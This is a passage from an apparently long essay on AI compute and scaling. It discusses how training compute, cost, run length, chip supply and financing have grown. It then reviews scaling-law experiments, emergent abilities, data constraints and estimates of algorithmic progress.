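The product, 3.65 times a year, is lower than the 4.17 that Epoch AI got by fitting training compute directly, because some models lack a chip count and others lack a run length. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product was 4.27, which was not statistically significantly different from 4.17.

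Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, could be a fourth factor. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small and the trend slight. Including it would not change the ranking of the other three factors.

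The ranking is also fairly stable under other changes to the analysis. With the five largest models instead of ten, the share of compute growth due to using more chips rises from 40% to 48%. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year.

Using more chips also required new methods. *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) describes how Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters. Each copy of the model was too big for one chip, so the developers spread its layers over 35 servers and split every layer across eight GPUs. The chips had to exchange results constantly without delaying one another. The engineers who made such clusters work therefore deserve some of the credit for the largest factor.

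### What the growth cost

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) built on earlier estimates in the 2024 AI Index, a yearly report on the field, to study the training costs of 45 models that had been among the ten largest at release. They estimated what each model's chips, servers and networking equipment had cost to buy, counted only the value this hardware lost during the training run, and added the cost of electricity. On this measure, the cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Using cloud rental prices instead gave costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.6 a year.

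Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cottier and colleagues expected their estimates to be within a factor of three or four of the true cost for models trained on GPUs, and within a factor of five for those trained on Google's TPUs. They estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, but buying the hardware for it would have cost about $800 million. The $40 million figure better reflects what a model costs a company that keeps its chips busy, while a newcomer would have to raise something closer to $800 million.

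More recent estimates of the growth rate are higher. Epoch AI now puts it at 3.5 times a year, though its table of training costs still carries the older figure of 2.4. Three models from that table show roughly where the truth lies for the largest language models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
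| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 5.3 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | 1.0 × 10^18 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of training rose 250-fold, or by a factor of 2.9 a year, while compute rose about 1,600-fold, so a dollar bought about 6.5 times as much compute by the end. On a log scale, 75% of the growth in compute came from companies choosing to spend more and 25% from cheaper compute. This fits the idea that good results attracted the money for larger runs.

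The same table also supports the suspicion that Epoch AI's compute figure for AlphaGo Zero leaves out self-play. Epoch AI lists that run at $600,000 and 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 10^15 FLOP per dollar. Google got 30 to 40 times as much compute per dollar when it trained GNMT in 2016 and a large image classifier in 2017. OpenAI's compute figure gives 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is normal for the models of 2018 and 2019. Very probably, the cost estimate includes the chips that played the games and the compute estimate doesn't.

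Epoch AI has also measured price-performance from chip sales. For every quarter since the start of 2023, it divided the total computing power of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them. Computing power per dollar has grown by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), after adjusting for inflation. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of that size means cost grows about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5.

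Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Newer chips cost more, but their speed has risen faster than their price. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance.

Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's score. The cost per operation can therefore fall faster than the 49% implies for developers who move from 16-bit to 8-bit training. On the other hand, the measure uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which no training run reaches.

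### Forecasts that the trend would become unaffordable

Rising costs led several analysts to predict an early end to the growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from OpenAI's finding that compute was growing about tenfold a year. The price of a computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The assumed limit for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

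At that pace, the trend would reach the company ceiling in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government ceiling in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 to 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, unless AI transformed the economy first. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology, a prediction Carey called bold.

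Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 using Google's cloud price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. By their trend line, the largest training run should have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. It would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later.

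Lohn and Musser also estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, a single training run on the trend line would have needed all of those chips in service for three years. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, that date would come only a year later. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already.

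They and Carey were right about that. On OpenAI's trend, compute would have grown 200,000-fold in five years, but GPT-4 in March 2023 used only about 140 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. In July 2025, Grok 4 used about a thousandth of the compute projected by Lohn and Musser's line.

But the trend didn't end for lack of money. GPT-4 cost about one five-hundredth of Carey's ceiling for a company, and GPT-3, which cost a few million dollars, had already fallen below Lohn and Musser's line in 2020. Both analyses gave upper limits, as Carey said explicitly. They showed that a 3.4-month doubling time could not last, whatever the real obstacle was.

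Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would come next. They expected developers to shift from building larger models to improving algorithms and pursuing narrower applications, and they suggested that OpenAI had already done so, since GPT-4 was slow to appear. GPT-4 came out 14 months after their paper, trained with about 67 times the compute of GPT-3. Growth in training compute slowed from the earlier fast trend to 4 to 5 times a year, which is much easier to pay for.

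Carey's calculation can be repeated for the slower trend. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it passes $1 billion in early 2026, $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in spring 2030. At 2.4 times a year, it passes $20 billion in late 2029 and $200 billion in mid-2032. These amounts cover the use of the hardware, not its full purchase price. At GPT-4's ratio of hardware price to the cost of the run, a $20 billion run would need $400 billion of equipment, although the ratio falls as runs get longer.

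### How long a run can usefully last

Longer training runs account for about a third of past growth in training compute, and they will probably be the first source of growth to run out. Epoch AI found that, among 38 language models since 2020 that were in the five largest at release, training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). A run can last until the model's release date, but at some point extending it wastes money.

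Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best model by a certain date. Starting early gives the run more time, but starting late lets the developer buy better chips and use better methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on that date achieves effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the methods) in proportion to

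L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI's more recent estimates are that chips give 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year and that better methods make each operation 3 times as effective each year. So g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40 per year, and the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the present rate of growth, frontier runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

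By the same formula, a run of 6 or 12 months achieves 94% as much as one of 8.6 months, while a run of 17 months achieves only 74%. A developer therefore has little reason to extend a run from six months to nine, and growth in run length may slow before it reaches the 8.6-month limit.

The best length for a training run depends mostly on how fast methods improve. In 2022 Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 years when they considered only better hardware, and 1.2 years when they added an estimate of algorithmic progress based on image classifiers. Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve 2 to 6 times a year, which alone would put the best length at from about 12 months down to 6.

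The model also assumes that developers buy their chips. A developer who could rent any number of chips for any period would do better to wait and then train very briefly on a huge cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, but they often commit to it for years, so their position is much like an owner's. The model also leaves out the value of using chips for other work before and after a run. For both reasons, nine months is better read as a rough ceiling than as a prediction of what developers will choose.

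If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4). To keep the old pace, developers would have to add chips faster, either by building clusters more quickly or by spreading one run over several sites. A single site may not be enough, because the capacity of the largest one is on course to grow just over twofold a year. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

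### Chip supply and the leading developers' share

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which has been growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs that growth is slowing further, but Epoch AI did not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

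Developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for as long as they can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. OpenAI's share therefore rose by a factor of 1.33. Multiplying the growth in world capacity by that rise in share and the 1.4-fold growth in run length gives 3 × 1.33 × 1.4 = 5.6 times a year, slightly more than the growth in training compute.

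Two of those three factors can add growth only temporarily, because run length has an economic limit and a share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's most likely figure for the chips then in operation.

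| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 38%. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about half of those. The rest went to smaller developers, to recommendation systems such as the one behind Instagram's feed, and to AI for images, biology and robotics, among other uses.

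The time for which a rising share can cover the gap follows from a short formula. If a developer's compute grows by a factor a each year and the world's by a factor w, its share grows from s₀ to s₁ in

ln(s₁ / s₀) / ln(a / w) years.

Epoch AI's own example gives OpenAI and Anthropic 20% between them, about what they had at the end of 2025, and lets them quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8. But that example is near the optimistic end. If world capacity grows at the 2.5 times a year of recent chip sales, or if the two companies try to match the fivefold growth of training runs, the room disappears much sooner:

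| Growth of the two companies | Growth of world capacity | Years from 20% to 80% | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 4.8 | autumn 2030 |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 2.9 | end of 2028 |
| 5× a year | 3× a year | 2.7 | autumn 2028 |
| 5× a year | 2.5× a year | 2.0 | end of 2027 |

If all five leading developers grew this fast from a joint share of 38%, they would reach 80% in about half the time. Some shifts in share also just move compute from one leading developer to another. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

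The largest training runs can also grow by taking a larger share of their developers' compute, since a final run uses only a small part of it. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At a third of that speed, the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have carried out about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 8.6 months, 25 times as much as Grok 4's training took. No company would stop serving users and running experiments for that long, and serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. But a developer could raise the final run's share by a quarter each year for several years, which would turn fourfold annual growth in its total compute into fivefold growth in its largest run.

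### Whether developers can keep paying

Companies have so far found money for compute more easily than the early forecasts assumed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Over a full year, spending at the 2026 rate would be about twice what Carey thought a company could spend on one experiment, though Anthropic's total covers all its research and serving all its users.

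Anthropic has also borrowed against revenue it didn't yet have. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion for data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for the next year or two, but the case shows only that investors will lend to an unusually fast-growing company backed by rich suppliers.

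Spending across the whole industry looks harder to sustain. Epoch AI expects yearly investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. As of June, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. To keep up fourfold growth, investment would then have to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49), even if chips kept improving at the recent rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed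 up the economy dramatically.

Compute would keep growing without it, but more slowly. If compute grew only as fast as chip sales do now, by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would double about every 9 months. If spending grew only with the economy, at 3% a year, and price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, compute would double about every 19 months, close to the pace before 2010. In an earlier response to Carey and to Lohn and Musser, Epoch AI expected even slower growth on such budgets.

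## Scaling experiments in supervised learning and language modelling

How much a slowdown in compute growth would matter depends on how much extra compute improves a model. Historical records can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, because methods improved while compute grew. In a scaling experiment, researchers control the compute by training the same kind of network on the same kind of data many times, changing only the network's size and the amount of training. If the larger runs do better, a new method can't be the reason.

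The results usually follow a power law, which means that multiplying the scale by a given factor always cuts the error by the same percentage. The exponent determines that percentage. With an exponent of 0.1, increasing the scale tenfold reduces the error to 10^−0.1 ≈ 79% of its previous value.

### Power laws across several tasks

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran the first broad set of experiments, described in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They used about 50 years of GPU time on four kinds of task. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the network that did best on each.

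| Task | Measure | Exponent for data | Fall with 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | error per token | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next word | loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Classifying images | error of first guess | 0.309 | 51% |
| Transcribing speech | error per character | 0.299 | 50% |

The power law didn't hold at every dataset size. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough data, error should stop falling, since some labels are wrong and some words are unpredictable, but none of the real tasks reached that point.

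Better methods lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Three quite different networks for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. A better optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, cut the loss for character prediction by about 5% at every dataset size. Because loss fell so slowly with more data (the exponent was 0.094), getting the same reduction from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much.

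One possible reason is that the exponent depends mostly on the data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponents for limited data from two properties of a text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as the context gets longer. Their formula, which has no adjustable constants, matched experiments with two kinds of network on two collections of text.

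Hestness and colleagues varied the amount of data and let the network grow with it, so compute rose faster than data. For word prediction, the size of the best network grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69. If the number of passes through the data stayed the same, compute grew as the amount of data to the power 1.69, and ten times the compute would have cut the loss by about 9%.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of compute directly, on Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each law holds only if the other two quantities aren't limiting performance. The shape of the network had little effect, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss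 by only a few percent.

An exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

### Models too large for their data

A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of it for a larger model. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Over the next two years, developers built models of up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

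In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. First they took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied model size within each. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many of each.

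Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The learning rate normally falls during training, and a model does best if the rate has finished falling when training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through, the rate was still high. This made short training look less effective than it is. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

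DeepMind then tested the new advice on a large scale. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the mix of training text, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of model size and the amount of training data. But the result matched the prediction from the smaller experiments, and it shows that two models trained with about the same compute can differ a lot in quality.

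### What ten or a hundred times the compute does to loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having too little training text.

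The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods:

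L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

With C = 6ND and the best split between N and D, the reducible part of the loss (everything above 1.8172) falls as a power of compute with the exponent

αβ / (α + β) = 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136 = 0.178.

Ten times the compute therefore leaves 10^−0.178, or 66%, of the reducible part. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
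|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | 7.2 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 238 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 6.8 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 774 billion | 12.7 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 6.6 |

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 7.2 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 7.2 equally likely tokens.

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053. The second lowers it by 0.035 and takes ten times as much additional compute. Returns diminish steeply, but how steep the decline looks depends on whether the floor is subtracted from the loss. The total loss falls by 2.7% and then 1.8%, while the reducible part falls by a third each time.

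The estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, almost half of the reducible loss in the last row. With the original constants, the floor is 1.69 and the loss falls by 0.114 over the two steps, compared with 0.088 in the table. All three rows are also extrapolations, because the largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

### From loss to ability

A small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of about 1%, yet Chinchilla answered 7.6 percentage points more of the exam questions correctly. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict or have nothing to do with exams.

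Scores on single tasks are much less regular than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others jumped, moved up and down, got worse, were very noisy or showed no trend.

Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. On one set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models' losses were too similar, while another study with a wider range of models found a clearer trend. A test of common sense gave a clean curve in one study and an uneven one in another that used fewer answer choices. So the 39% is good evidence that task scores are hard to forecast from small models, but it doesn't mean that compute failed to help on the other 61%.

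The typical forecasting error is also fairly small. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues predicted accuracy on 66 tasks. Standard S-shaped curves were off by 3.56% on average, and a neural network trained to forecast the scores was off by 1.99%.

The most disputed cases are sudden jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it, and they listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

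One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI suspected that the cause was the network's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, also failed when trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP but succeeded with 2.5 × 10^24, so more compute was enough to solve the problem without a different method.

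Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability as language models grow come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, the model scores about p^L. As p improves steadily, this score stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

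An example from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) shows how scoring only whole answers can make steady improvement look like a jump. On one benchmark, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer took three tokens, the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of single tokens right. Per-token accuracy then rose by 19 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and 13 points per doubling between the last two, so improvement didn't speed up. Part of the apparent jump comes from the lack of a model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

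Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two measures, both all-or-nothing.

This doesn't fully settle the matter. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of these tasks improved while the scores stayed flat. They had also argued that all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where an answer doesn't have several parts to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the jumps on multiple-choice tasks by pointing out that the score changes only once the right option becomes the most likely one. *Emergent Abilities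 in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the jumps disappear and calls one of the thresholds that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect them very strict. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measures to address their criticism and still reports abrupt changes.

The argument about scoring probably explains the shape of the curve for arithmetic and many other tasks, but the improvement was still real. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people, so they benefited from the rise from 8% to 80%. The dispute matters a lot for forecasting what the next model will do, but much less for whether compute improves models, since both sides agree that the larger models did better.

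### How well the laws hold at larger scale

The best recent test of the laws was a forecast made before the result was known. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page on one of a series of research models, the developers fitted a scaling law to small runs and registered a prediction for a run of 10^23 FLOP. The prediction used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Because loss changes so slowly with compute, that corresponds to an error of about 11% in compute on the corrected Chinchilla formula, which is still very accurate. OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4, which is among the companies' internal records.

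Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Marin's run, so this test doesn't show that the same curve continues to the largest models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data because different ranges can have different slopes.

The exact formula also matters more the further researchers extrapolate. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla formula with the one from Kaplan and colleagues, in which model size and data interact instead of adding up separately. In one test, the new formula's error on the most distant predictions was only about 6% lower than Chinchilla's when fitted to a full grid of training runs, but about one-sixth of Chinchilla's when fitted to a sparse subset. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters if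 researchers tune each run carefully.

Developers of current models often ignore the 20-to-1 rule on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run for users. The formula predicts that a model of 20 billion parameters, trained with Chinchilla's compute on 4.9 trillion tokens, would reach a loss of 1.991. With the best split between parameters and tokens, a model could reach that loss with 56% of the compute. A developer who serves millions of users may gladly accept the extra training expense, but judging such a model by its training compute overstates how good it should be.

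### When the data run out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. This assumption is becoming harder to satisfy, because the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) by Kim, Kotha and colleagues.

One study tested training with unlimited compute but limited data. With only 200 million tokens, repeating the text or enlarging the model lowered the loss at first and then raised it. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models had begun to overfit, learning details of the training text that don't carry over to new text.

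Changes in method made the extra compute useful again. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 times the normal weight decay, which discourages overfitting by keeping parameters small. Loss then fell steadily towards an estimated limit of 3.43 as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of techniques, however much compute it used.

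Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N / U,

where R is the number of extra passes through the data, U the number of distinct tokens and P a constant found by experiment. Repeated text still teaches the model something, but each extra pass also does harm, and it does more harm to a large model with little data.

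They then used each formula to choose models to train on 500 million distinct tokens. With the original formula, doubling the compute from 1 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP raised perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44, so the model got worse. With the new formula, which led to a larger model and fewer passes over the data, perplexity fell from 18.48 to 17.73. These runs were about 25 million times smaller than Grok 4's, and nobody has published a comparable test near the frontier. Still, they show that more compute, which allows a larger model and more training, improves results only if the data and the method can make use of it.

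### Why the experiments can't divide the credit

A scaling law gives the return on compute for one method. It can't divide the progress since 2012 between compute and better methods.

Gopher and Chinchilla are a small-scale example of the difficulty. According to the corrected formula, a model with the best split between parameters and tokens could match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so knowing the right split had about the same effect as doubling compute. Experiments that followed the old advice at every size would not have revealed this, because they would have measured only how fast oversized models improve.

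Hestness and colleagues found that better methods lowered the scaling curve without changing its slope. Such a method is worth a fixed multiple of compute, so comparing old and new models gives the same answer at any size. With methods that do change the slope, the gain depends on how much compute the developer has, and there is no single correct way to split it between compute and the method. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, stronger weight decay gave an exponent of 1.02 for model size, three times the 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, while the standard method stopped improving altogether.

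## Statistical studies that separate compute from better methods

To measure what better methods have added, researchers compare models built in different years with different amounts of compute. They fit a regression, a formula that predicts each model's performance from its training compute and release date. The compute effect is the improvement that comes with more training compute. The date effect is the improvement in newer models at equal compute, which researchers interpret as algorithmic progress, a term that usually covers better data as well as better algorithms.

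Dividing the date effect by the compute effect expresses progress in methods as an equivalent increase in compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a test score, and models released a year later score 5 points more with the same compute. The year's new methods then have the same effect as using 10^(5/10), or 3.2, times the compute. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. If training compute grows 4-fold in a year and efficiency grows 3.2-fold, effective compute grows 12.8-fold.

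### The first estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) fixed the level of performance and measured how much compute newer networks needed to reach it, a simpler method than regression. They trained a series of later image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

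"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This is the product of a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency and the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI had reported. On a log scale, the growth in training compute accounts for 80% of the increase.

Small choices had a large effect on the 44-fold estimate. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedules of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Progress also varied by task. The compute required for machine translation fell 61-fold in three years.

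Hernandez and Brown thought that their method underestimated overall progress, because it only measures progress made after somebody has reached the chosen level of performance. The factor of 44, for example, doesn't include AlexNet's own big advance on earlier methods. They guessed that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied regression to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and data become more effective each year:

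L = A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β,

where Y is the number of years since a base year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. They left out the floor E, which their data couldn't determine well.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. At that rate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 22,000, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, the growth in actual compute therefore accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute, which is the product of the two.

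Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the improvement in the models' predictions among the factors behind it. The method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models and more data accounted for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Across all the pairs of models they compared, compute's share was roughly 60–95%.

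They warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally. No pair of models in their data showed a gain that large, and some innovations may help only at large scale. Compute and methods had also improved together, so the data fit many different splits of the credit between them about equally well.

### How uncertain the yearly rate is

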